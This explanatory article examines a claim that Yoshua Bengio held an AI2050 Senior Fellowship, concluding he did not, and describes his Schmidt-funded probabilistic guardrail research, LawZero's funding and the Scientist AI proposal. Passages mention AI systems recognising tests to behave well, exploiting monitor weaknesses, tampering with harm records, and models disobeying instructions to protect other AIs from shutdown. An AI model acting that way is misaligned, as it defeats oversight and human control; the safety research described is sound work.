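# Yoshua Bengio, the AI2050 Senior Fellowship and Schmidt funding for his AI safety research

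## Did Yoshua Bengio receive an AI2050 Senior Fellowship?

The funder's public records show no AI2050 Senior Fellowship for Yoshua Bengio from 2022 to 2025. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, launched AI2050 in February 2022 as a fellowship programme for artificial intelligence researchers. A report of unknown origin lists Bengio among that year's Senior Fellows. The Schmidts' philanthropy has funded him, but through a separate grant programme for AI safety.

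Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI research institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for pioneering work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Since 2023 he has focused largely on AI safety, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that researches it.

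### How AI2050 works

At the launch, Schmidt Futures announced that the Schmidts would commit $125 million over five years. Eric Schmidt and James Manyika conceived the programme and co-chair it. Manyika was then an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures and later became a senior vice president at Google. The idea came partly from *The Age of AI*, which Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher. The programme has since moved to Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that the couple founded in 2024 to combine their science funding.

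The co-chairs built AI2050 around what they call a motivating question. They ask researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be "hugely beneficial to society", and then to explain what happened and which problems people had to solve.

*Working List of Hard Problems in AI* (Manyika, 2023) sorts the possible answers into ten problems. Three concern the technology itself: getting past the limits of current systems, making them secure and reliable, and keeping control of far more powerful ones. Another three cover the use of AI against problems such as disease and climate change, its economic effects, and who gets to take part in building it. The other four are responsible deployment, rivalry between countries and companies, how institutions adapt, and what people will live for if they no longer have to work. Bengio's current safety research would fit easily under the problem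 of control, so the programme's scope would not have kept him out.

The nonprofit Schmidt Sciences picks AI2050 fellows through closed nominations, so nobody can apply, according to its *Fellows Community* page, which lists the fellows by year. The Senior Fellowship goes to established leaders in their field, generally five a year and sometimes more when the pool is strong. The Early Career Fellowship goes to postdoctoral and pre-tenure researchers, generally fifteen a year. Both fund a particular project, typically one that crosses disciplines and that ordinary funders would be slow to support.

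### Who the 2022 fellows were

Schmidt Futures named five people at the launch: economist Erik Brynjolfsson and computer scientist Percy Liang, both of Stanford; Daniela Rus, director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley; and John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford. It also described some of their projects. Liang was studying foundation models, the very large models on which developers build many applications. Rus was developing a brain-inspired design called liquid neural networks, and Russell was working on probabilistic programming to make AI easier to interpret and provably safe.

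Bengio is not among the five people named in the launch announcement, but the announcement doesn't rule out that he received a fellowship. Schmidt Futures wrote that the first cohort "includes" these five, and it planned to name another round of fellows later in 2022.

Two later announcements make that very unlikely. When Schmidt Futures presented its first Early Career Fellows, it wrote that they would join the 5 Senior Fellows "who were named in February 2022". The following year, when it announced seven new Senior Fellows, it again counted 5 Senior Fellows in the 2022 cohort, along with 15 Early Career Fellows. The second round of 2022 added only Early Career Fellows.

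Schmidt Sciences' current fellows page lists the same five Senior Fellows for 2022. Bengio does not appear in any of the four cohorts from 2022 to 2025, as either a Senior Fellow or an Early Career Fellow. Two assistant professors at Mila are listed as Early Career Fellows, David Rolnick in 2024 and David Adelani in 2025.

The 2026 cohort has six Senior Fellows, and announcements from their home institutions and networks identify four. The UVA School of Data Science named the philosopher and data scientist David Danks in *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, congratulated Francis Bach and Bernhard Schölkopf. Moore and Halpern (2026) named the economist Sendhil Mullainathan in *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*. With two fellows unidentified, these announcements don't rule out Bengio, but a 2026 award would not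 make the report about 2022 true.

### The awardee directory

Schmidt Sciences also keeps a directory of the people it funds across all its programmes. *Awardees* lists Bengio under Science of Trustworthy AI, a grant programme for safety research. His own entry, *Yoshua Bengio*, lists the same programme and describes a project on safety guardrails in one sentence, but gives no year or fellowship title. An earlier copy of the entry uses the programme's former name, AI Safety Science.

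For comparison, Schmidt Sciences' page *Percy Liang* lists Liang, a Senior Fellow from the first cohort, as "Professor, AI2050 Senior Fellow", and gives the year as 2022 and the programme as AI2050.

The directory is too patchy to rely on heavily. Brynjolfsson and Rus are missing, although both were Senior Fellows in 2022, and Bengio's entry puts Mila in the USA, although the institute is in Montreal. More importantly, a researcher can hold an AI2050 fellowship and appear only under another programme. Dawn Song and Surya Ganguli both became Senior Fellows in 2025, but the directory lists Song under Science of Trustworthy AI and Ganguli under Schmidt Science Polymaths. The roboticist Andrea Bajcsy is also listed under Science of Trustworthy AI, and Kohlhaas (2026) reports in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* that Bajcsy has since won an AI2050 fellowship.

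So the directory is good evidence that Bengio has a safety grant, but rather weak evidence that he has nothing else. From the directory alone, one could reasonably suspect that he also held an AI2050 fellowship and that whoever compiled the entries had left it out. The case against the fellowship has to rest on the cohort lists.

### What a missing name can prove

Absence from the fellows page is stronger evidence if the page is complete. Its counts match the published totals, which they would not if a fellow's name had been dropped. The page lists 20 people for 2022, 26 for 2023 and 25 for 2024. That makes 71, the number of researchers Schmidt Sciences (2024) gave for the whole AI2050 community when it announced the third cohort. Another 28 fellows in 2025 brought the total to 99, the figure The American Bazaar reported when that cohort was announced.

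Schmidt Sciences may have got its totals by counting its own list, in which case this check would miss any mistake in the list. Its editors also update the page. Gillian Hadfield, for example, was at the University of Toronto in the 2023 announcement and is now listed as a professor at Johns Hopkins. They could also have removed a name, so the announcements from the time matter more than the current page. Schmidt Futures wrote them when it had just chosen the fellows, and it had no evident reason to leave out one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, whom a funder launching a new programme would normally name first.

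Nominations are closed, so Bengio could have been nominated unsuccessfully in 2022, or have turned down an offer, without leaving a public trace. He may also conceivably have received AI2050 money outside the fellowships. None of these would have made him a Senior Fellow. An unannounced fellowship is possible, but it would be odd for a programme that names its fellows every year and publishes the research it pays for. Taking that possibility seriously would require a document from the time, such as an award letter or an acknowledgement of AI2050 funding in one of Bengio's papers.

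### What the fellowships paid

When Schmidt Futures launched AI2050, it announced $125 million for the whole programme over five years but did not specify an amount per fellow. Any dollar figure for a 2022 fellowship for Bengio is therefore unsupported, as is the claim that he received one.

In 2023 Schmidt Futures allocated up to $7 million for its seven new Senior Fellows, an average of up to $1 million each. From 2024 on, the totals cover both grades of fellow, so they don't show how much a Senior Fellow gets. University of Toronto's *Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Sheila McIlraith awarded AI2050 fellowships* gives the total for 2025, and The American Bazaar gives the duration. For 2026 there is a total, and the University of Virginia also published the amount of Danks's award.

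| Cohort | Fellows | Published funding | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 senior, 15 early career | No sum per fellow | Not stated | Schmidt Futures; Schmidt Futures |
| 2023 | 7 senior, 19 early career | Up to $7 million for the 7 senior fellows | Not stated | Schmidt Futures; Schmidt Sciences |
| 2024 | 5 senior, 20 early career | Up to $12 million for all 25 | Two years | Schmidt Sciences |
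| 2025 | 7 senior, 21 early career | More than $18 million for all 28 | Three years | University of Toronto; The American Bazaar |
| 2026 | 6 senior, 22 early career | Up to $16 million for all 28; $1 million for Danks | Three years | Kohlhaas; UVA School of Data Science |

The amount and length of the first five Senior Fellows' 2022 awards are unpublished. The 2023 average and Danks's award both match $1 million, but the 2022 awards may have differed because the terms have changed over the years. The fellows page now lists a three-year award for Senior Fellows, while an older copy of the page from Schmidt Sciences listed a two-year one.

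### Other ways Bengio could have taken part

AI2050 also drew on people who were not fellows. At the launch, Schmidt Futures described an expert group that would help find and support the programme's work. The first invitations went to people who had collaborated on the hard problems list and to contributors to an issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that Manyika was editing. Schmidt Futures did not name the invitees.

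The hard problems list doesn't show whether Bengio received a fellowship either. Manyika credits "numerous conversations" with people at the forefront of AI research and with others who study its effects on society, but names only the two co-chairs. Bengio would have been an obvious person to consult, but these documents don't show whether anyone did, and advising on the list would be different from holding a fellowship.

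### Where the report may have come from

The origin of the report is unknown, and the explanation that follows is inference. A careless reader or a piece of software could have conflated real facts about Bengio with real facts about AI2050.

Bengio is a Senior Fellow, but at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, where he co-directs the Learning in Machines & Brains programme. His standard biographies include the title, among them the OECD's profile *Yoshua Bengio*. SCAI's *Yoshua BENGIO*, a biography on a Singapore government site, gives the CIFAR title and, in the next sentence, describes him as the most cited computer scientist in the world in 2022 by h-index (a measure that combines the number of a researcher's papers with how often others cite them). A summary of a text like that could easily include a senior fellowship dated 2022, though this would not explain the mention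 of Schmidt.

Stuart Russell's place in the first cohort might supply one. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Schmidt Futures Launches AI2050 to Protect Our Human Future* (2022) announced Russell's fellowship on 17 February 2022 and mentioned provable safety among the goals of the project. Russell and Bengio are both senior computer scientists who warn about the risks of advanced AI, so someone working from memory could swap one for the other. The dates fit Russell much better. According to Fortune (2026), Bengio's worries grew in the wake of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, nine months after the first AI2050 fellows were announced. (This tells against a fellowship for safety work in particular. It would not rule out one for his earlier research.)

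The most likely source of confusion, though, is the AI2050 website. Schmidt Sciences filed an item there as "AI2050 News", dated 18 February 2025, about $10 million in grants for AI safety research. It sits directly above two items about the 2024 AI2050 fellows. The safety grants belonged to the other programme, then called AI Safety Science, and Schmidt Sciences named Bengio first when it introduced that programme's researchers. A reader who found the grants through the AI2050 site could well have mistaken the recipients for AI2050 fellows. That would explain the funder and the programme in the report, but not the year, which may have come from AI2050's launch date, or the word "Senior", which may have come from the CIFAR title.

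## What did Schmidt Sciences fund Bengio to do?

Schmidt Sciences funded Bengio to develop quantitative safety guardrails. These guardrails estimate the probability that an AI's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is above a set limit. Schmidt Sciences has published very little about the project, but Bengio and six co-authors described the general method in much more detail in a paper released in August 2024, six months before the funder announced the grant.

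### The grant

Schmidt Sciences announced the first 27 projects of its AI Safety Science programme on 11 February 2025, in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). In a later notice, it put the total at "more than $10 million", an average of at least $370,000 per project. The announcement gives no maximum per project, and Bengio's share could be well above or below the average.

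The terms of Schmidt Sciences' later funding calls don't apply to Bengio's grant. *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months on models that do extra computation while working out an answer. For 2026, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another.

Besides money, Schmidt Sciences offered the first researchers computing support from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and API access to OpenAI's models. The announcement doesn't show which teams used them.

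Bengio's undated directory entry gives no sum and lists no publications. Schmidt Sciences says there that the guardrails focus on "mitigating risks rather than just detecting dangerous capabilities". The project's title is probably "LLM-Derived Guardrail for Frontier Models as a Step Towards a Cautious Scientist AI" (an LLM is a large language model). Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists this title in a group of 27 without naming the researchers, but no other title in the group mentions a guardrail, and ARIA (2024), a British government research agency, used the phrase "Cautious Scientist AI" for Bengio's research agenda.

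The project was a slightly awkward fit for the programme. In *SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft agenda from September 2024, Schmidt Sciences wanted better ways to test language models. It excluded research into catastrophic risk and the development of new methods for making AI safer, and a guardrail is such a method. But Schmidt Sciences expected some work of this kind to come out of the research anyway, and it asked which probability measures could give "quantifiable levels of assurance" and how to calculate them. Bengio's paper addresses nearly the same question. By the spring 2025 call, Schmidt Sciences had also added "improving" to a goal that had previously covered only testing and evaluating.

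### Why Bengio wants more than tests

Developers usually look for danger in an AI by giving it difficult requests and seeing whether it misbehaves. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that these tests are useful and should be legally required, but that passing them proves little. People may use the AI in conditions the testers didn't reproduce, and attackers may try things no tester thought of. The AI may also recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

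Bengio considers these tests spot checks, which estimate the risk of the whole system from a few special cases. A guardrail would judge each action when the AI proposes it. Developers would then not need to show in advance that the AI is safe in every situation, which is impossible to test. They would need a trustworthy estimate of each action's risk, and getting one is most of the difficulty.

### From rival theories to a blocked action

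*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of rival theories about the world. Each theory is a full probabilistic account of where the data come from. For an agent, it gives the probability of everything that could happen after a given action in a given situation.

The system gives every theory a starting weight, called its prior. When data arrive, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. The result is the posterior weight. Theories that predicted the data well gain weight and the others lose it.

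Each theory also gives a probability that the proposed action causes harm, which the method treats as a yes-or-no event. To settle what counts as harm, developers would need a process that produces data about it, though not an exact written safety rule. Bengio and colleagues leave that process to future work. They suggest that the system could start from instructions in ordinary language and keep several interpretations of them, each with its own probability, to avoid committing to a wrong one. This helps only if a correct interpretation is among the candidates.

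The system now has to combine many harm probabilities into one estimate. A weighted average, the obvious method, can be badly wrong if the true theory is in the minority. The paper compares the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority can outvote the member who is right. Following the most pessimistic member would never understate the danger, but it could let a single alarmist stop everything.

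Their compromise is to multiply each theory's weight by its harm probability and pick the theory with the largest product. That theory's harm probability becomes the estimate. Suppose there are two theories and the operator blocks any action with an estimate above 0.1.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

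The weighted average is 0.009 + 0.06 = 0.069, so a guardrail based on averaging allows the action. The product rule picks theory B, takes its harm probability of 0.6 as the estimate, and blocks the action. (The product only selects the theory. Comparing B's product of 0.06 with the limit would wrongly let the action through.)

The product rule has stopped an action that had a 60% chance of causing harm if theory B is correct, but was 99% safe if theory A is correct. It will often make that mistake. With these harm probabilities, it keeps blocking the action until B's weight falls below about 0.016, while averaging would allow the action at any weight below about 0.15.

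More data can lower B's weight if the two theories predict different observations. But some theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They think a mentor could plausibly remedy it by showing the agent harmless ways to behave.

The product rule is also not always stricter than the average. If theory A's harm probability rises from 0.01 to 0.09 and nothing else changes, A's product becomes 0.081, which is larger than B's. The rule then selects A and allows the action at an estimate of 0.09, while the average rises to 0.141 and would block it. Raising A's harm probability has therefore lowered the rule's estimate from 0.6 to 0.09, and if theory B is correct, the guardrail allows an action that is more likely than not to do harm.

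### What the guarantees cover

This failure doesn't contradict the paper's theorem about the product rule, because the theorem applies only after enough data. It also requires that the observations be independent and come from a source that doesn't change. The theories must be distinct and countable, meaning that one could number them in a list, and the true theory must be among them with a prior above zero.

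Under those conditions, the weight of the true theory approaches one as data accumulate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some finite number of observations, the product rule's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. Once the true theory has the largest weight, another theory can match its product, and so be picked by the rule, only if it has a higher harm probability.

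In the example that went wrong, theory B was correct but had a weight of only 0.1, so the guarantee did not yet apply. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed before the guarantee applies, so an operator could not tell from the theorem alone whether a guardrail had reached that point.

The requirement that the true theory be in the set also matters. An appendix gives the example of what is in effect a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories possible, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. As the tosses continue, the system swings infinitely often between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. This is a serious limitation because any real set of theories about the world will leave things out, although the authors hope that later bounds could work with partial explanations.

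Independence is the least realistic assumption for an agent, whose actions affect what it observes next and whose behaviour changes as it learns. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a separate result that doesn't need independent data. Carrying over the product rule directly gives a very weak bound, because it means dividing the largest product by two small numbers, the accepted chance of error and the true theory's prior. In the two-theory example, with a 5% chance of error and a prior of 0.1, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 12, which is no help because no probability can exceed 1.

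The system gets a useful upper bound on the probability of harm from a shortlist of theories. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory on the shortlist. If α is smaller than the accepted chance of error multiplied by the true theory's prior, the chance that the estimate ever falls below the true probability of harm is at most the accepted chance of error.

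When α is 0.05, the shortlist in the example includes both theories, because theory B has 0.1 of the total weight. The estimate is 0.6 whether theory A's harm probability is 0.01 or 0.09, and the guardrail blocks the action in both cases, so the shortlist fixes the defect in the product rule.

The drawback is more caution. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows the true theory's prior, and with many theories it will usually be tiny. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a 5% chance of error, α has to be below about 0.00005. The shortlist then includes some very improbable theories, and any one of them can block an action.

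### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines which features pay, and payouts vary randomly around the resulting average. The agent favours arms it expects to pay well, but if a single payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The setup is meant to imitate cases where the user's aim, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

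There are only 1,024 possible hidden strings, so a computer can calculate the posterior weights exactly. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each: the product rule, the shortlist rule, plain averaging, and one that uses the true probability of harm, which a real guardrail wouldn't know.

The shortlist rule's performance depended heavily on α. With α near zero, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it seldom blocked anything, and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed much like plain averaging, sometimes slightly better or worse. The product rule was about as conservative as a shortlist with a small α, even though the data violated its independence assumption. Plain averaging produced no explosions when the limit was strict, but many when it was looser.

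These results are rather disappointing, since the cautious rules showed no clear gain over averaging. But the set-up favoured averaging, because the hidden string was drawn at random from exactly the distribution that the agent used as its prior. The agent's starting beliefs were therefore as good as they could be. Caution should matter more when the prior is wrong, which this experiment didn't test.

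A further check measured how often the shortlist estimate was above the true probability of harm when the agent chose arms at random and no guardrail intervened. For larger α, this happened considerably more often than the theoretical guarantee required, but mostly for the safer actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a shortlist with a large α usually underestimated the danger, so the overall rate of overestimates makes the method look safer than it is.

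Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions when the limit was 0.1, because 25 actions in a row, each with a 10% chance of disaster, end in disaster about 93% of the time. To keep the risk over 25 such actions below 10%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.004. An agent that takes thousands of actions would need a far lower limit, and the guardrail would then have to estimate very small probabilities accurately.

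### From 1,024 theories to the real world

No computer can list every theory of the real world and weigh each one exactly. Bengio and colleagues propose amortised inference, training a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior weights so that it can answer quickly when the agent is about to act. The guardrail also has to search for a cautious theory each time it checks an action, and the same approach might speed up that search. They add that a language model's existing knowledge could serve as the prior. The words "LLM-Derived" in the grant's probable title suggest that the Schmidt project was meant to work on this step, though the funder hasn't published enough to confirm it.

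Bengio sees a major advantage in this approach because such a network's estimates can converge towards the true posterior as computing power increases. Extra computation could therefore make the guardrail safer, whereas in most catastrophe scenarios a more powerful AI makes things worse. But the argument is about the limit of unlimited computing power, and a network of any practical size will be wrong in places. An agent could learn to propose exactly those actions whose danger the network underestimates. This seems the most worrying of the open problems the paper lists, because the theorems assume exact posterior weights and guarantee nothing when the approximation is bad.

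An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well, so a shortlist with a small enough α will very probably keep both. If tampering also counts as harm under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This again depends on a definition of harm that includes the right things.

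### Later work

Bengio and colleagues published the paper in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The full text they released has no acknowledgements section, and the first version came out before the grant, so there is no basis for crediting the result to Schmidt funding.

CIFAR lists a related project under Bengio's name, "Sampling latent explanations from LLMs for safe and interpretable reasoning". Judging by the title, it addresses the similar problem of getting candidate explanations from a language model so that a system can reason over them.

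## How much of Bengio's safety work has Schmidt money supported?

Schmidt Sciences has supported Bengio's safety work through the guardrail grant of February 2025 and a donation to LawZero before its launch that June. Neither amount is public, and the grant and the donation may be the same money. Both came after Bengio had turned to safety research. By late 2026, Schmidt money was probably a small part of what donors and governments had given or promised LawZero.

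### When Bengio turned to catastrophic risk

Bengio dates his shift to AI safety to 2023. In LawZero's 2025 launch announcement, he described the organisation as the result of "the new scientific direction I undertook in 2023", after seeing how quickly private labs were moving towards artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. LawZero gives the same year in its biography of him and adds that he decided to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic AI risks.

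He gave a similar account in a January 2026 interview, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). He recalled feeling "desperate" three years earlier about where AI was heading, around the time he began to understand that very powerful AIs could cause a catastrophe. He said motivated cognition had kept him from understanding this sooner. People avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image, he said, and he did too until he began to wonder whether his children would have a future.

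All of these accounts come from Bengio or his organisation, so they count as a single source. But he is the best source on his own change of mind, and he has no obvious reason to say it happened later than it did.

By his own account, Bengio changed direction at least ten months after Schmidt Futures named the first AI2050 Senior Fellows. A multi-year award from 2022 could still have been running in 2023, and he might have spent the rest of it on safety. But Schmidt Futures could hardly have chosen him for work he had not yet started.

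### Who paid for his research around 2022

The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC), a federal agency that funds university research, gave Bengio two grants that cover these years. The government's grants database lists the first under *Discovery Horizons*, a programme for projects that cross disciplines. It is worth C$499,400 and runs from April 2022 to March 2027. NSERC changed the amount in July 2025, so the original award may have been larger or smaller.

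The second grant, NSERC's *Gerhard Herzberg Canada Gold Medal for Science and Engineering*, is worth C$555,000 and runs from April 2023 to March 2028. It comes with a prize for Canada's most outstanding scientists, and NSERC lists student training among the grant's purposes. If Bengio spends both grants evenly, they provide about C$211,000 a year during the four years they overlap.

NSERC's entries describe the two programmes rather than Bengio's projects, so they don't show how much of the money, if any, went to safety. The Discovery Horizons grant, a multi-year award to Bengio that began in 2022, is federal money and has no connection to Schmidt.

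Bengio also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, but his biography doesn't list its funding amount. He may well have had other grants in those years, so the NSERC money is a minimum.

### The money behind LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 with more than 15 researchers. Mila, which had incubated LawZero, became its operating partner. LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, Bengio's proposal for an AI that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own.

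Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported that LawZero started with $30 million and named one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as backers. LawZero's announcement identifies the Schmidt organisation as Schmidt Sciences. It also lists the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology; Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving; and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months.

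That list may overstate the number of donors. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation hosts donor-advised funds, accounts whose owners recommend gifts to charities. On its website, LawZero credits one gift to Tallinn and a fund of this kind, and another to Tallinn and the charity Founders Pledge, so some of the names on the list are channels for one person's money.

LawZero has since announced three more sources of support.

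| Date | Funder | Published amount | Intended use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and others | US$30 million in total | Starting LawZero | Bloomberg; LawZero |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Not disclosed | Safety benchmarks and algorithms | LawZero |
| July 2026 | NVIDIA | Computing resources of undisclosed value | Training and testing parts of Scientist AI | LawZero |
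| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million | More researchers, computing power and a Berlin office | LawZero |

The Gates grant brought the total to more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. That suggests a grant of around US$5 million, but both totals are rounded and other gifts may have arrived over the summer.

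The government money took most of 2026 to arrange. In February, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that identified LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported that at that point LawZero couldn't say how much money it wanted from Ottawa or in total. LawZero had about 30 employees, planned to grow to more than 100, and expected to spend most of its money on computing power.

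The two governments announced their support on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that LawZero had secured the full C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) called it a commitment of "up to" that amount, so the figure is a maximum. The announcement did not include a breakdown by country. According to Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, part of the computing infrastructure will be in Canada, where LawZero is working with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

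### How large Schmidt's share could be

Neither Schmidt Sciences nor LawZero has published the size of the Schmidt donation, but the totals put a rough limit on its share. At about 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the government commitment is worth up to US$210 million. Adding the earlier US$35 million brings the total to US$245 million. If Schmidt Sciences gave the entire US$30 million at the launch, which is very implausible, its share would be about 12%. The true share should be well below this, unless the governments pay much less than they promised or Schmidt Sciences has given more without announcing it.

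The limit barely narrows down Schmidt Sciences' share of LawZero's first-year funding, which could have been a large part of the US$30 million or a tiny one. Early money may also have mattered out of proportion to its size, because it helped pay for the team that LawZero could later present to the governments.

Schmidt's donation to LawZero and the guardrail grant could be the same money. Schmidt Sciences announced the grant in February 2025, while Mila was still incubating LawZero, and LawZero thanked its donors for gifts made during that phase. If they were the same, and the grant matched the programme's average of at least $370,000 per project, Schmidt would have supplied a little over 1% of the starting funds. Bloomberg named Schmidt first, but this is weak evidence of a larger gift, since a reporter might start with the most famous name.

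### Who controls LawZero

Bengio runs LawZero with co-president Sam Ramadori. Its six board members are Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, who is the chair; Bengio; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila; and John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce. None of these positions is at a Schmidt organisation. LawZero also has an unpaid Global Advisory Council, whose members include Jacinda Ardern and Stefan Löfven, former prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden. LawZero announced Ardern's appointment in *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*.

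At its launch, LawZero said it had chosen to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". On its website, it now thanks "government partners" and promises insulation only from market pressures. The change is understandable, since the Canadian and German governments have become by far its largest declared backers, but they have interests of their own. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented the investment as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", Riehl reported. For anyone worried about funders influencing LawZero, the two governments are probably a bigger concern than Schmidt.

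### What Scientist AI would learn

Today's chatbots learn in two main stages. They first learn to predict the next piece of text in documents people wrote, and developers then reward them for answers people like. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio argued that both stages can give an AI goals nobody intended. It may pick up a drive for self-preservation from imitating people, and it may learn to seek things nobody asked for because they help it earn rewards.

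Bengio's evidence about imitation is that some models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as a way of earning rewards, but it is very human behavior. Wiblin was surprised that Bengio put so much weight on imitation when companies are deliberately training models to pursue goals. Bengio said that both imitation and this training worry him.

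Scientist AI would instead take a statement in ordinary language, along with some context, and estimate the probability that the statement is true. Developers could train it on the same raw text as today's models, but they would label most sentences as "communication acts", meaning that somebody made the claim and it may be false. They would label a much smaller set, such as proved theorems and recorded scientific measurements, as facts.

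The system would also have to handle statements that haven't been labeled true or false, which statisticians call latent variables. It would look for such statements that explain the text and give each one a probability. In Bengio's example, a person claims that the Earth is flat. The developers would include "the Earth is flat" among the latent statements, so the system would have to estimate whether the claim was true as well as explain why the person made it.

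As an example with invented numbers, suppose the system starts out giving a flat Earth a 50% probability. It expects to see flat-Earth posts with a probability of 90% if the Earth is flat, and 30% if it is round, since some groups hold false beliefs. The posts alone would raise the probability of a flat Earth to 75%. Then the system receives a measurement that is 99% likely on a round Earth and 0.1% likely on a flat one. If the posts and the measurement are otherwise independent, the probability of a flat Earth falls to about 0.3%.

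Without the measurement, the system would have rated the wrong answer as more likely. Bengio concedes that most topics people would ask about have no ground truth in the data, especially psychology, history and what people want. On those topics, the system has to rely on its understanding of why people say things, which the example represents with the 30% figure. If the system had set that figure at 90%, the posts would not have changed its estimate at all. Nobody can look up the right value, and I think the promise of honesty is hardest to test here.

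Bengio says the system can learn by minimizing an objective that is lowest for the Bayesian predictor, which fits the data while keeping its description of the world short. As with the guardrail, his guarantees apply to the ideal predictor, which real training would only approximate.

Scientist AI should have no goals because nothing in its training rewards it for what happens after it answers. LawZero calls this consequence invariance. Wiblin compared such a system to a weather model, which predicts rain without wanting it to rain.

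LawZero sees two main uses for the predictor. As a guardrail, it could improve the monitors that companies already run on their agents. As a research aid, it would suggest explanations for data and estimate how likely each one is. LawZero gave drug discovery as an example when it announced the Gates grant.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

In 2025 LawZero presented Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. By the 2026 interview, Bengio was prioritizing honesty and planning an agent. He said he had focused too much on systems that don't act, when companies and their customers want agents.

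For each possible action, the agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then favour the actions with the highest probabilities. The goals would come from outside the predictor, which would still only answer questions.

Wiblin pointed out that people had once cited this trick to criticize the plan. If a few lines of code can turn a harmless predictor into an agent, the predictor's lack of goals offers little protection once other people can use it.

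Bengio accepts that the conversion is possible and wants to keep the safety guarantees when he makes it. A clever agent could get around a separate, weaker guardrail, so he would train the agent with the same mathematics as the predictor. The predictor would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and could reject a question when that reliability is too low.

This is a reasonable reply, but the estimate of reliability also comes from an imperfect neural network. Rejecting uncertain questions would not stop actions that the predictor is confidently wrong about.

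The reply also doesn't cover someone who builds an agent from the predictor and leaves out the safety goal. Bengio told Goldman that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands". He said LawZero's board will help decide whom to work with and how to share the research.
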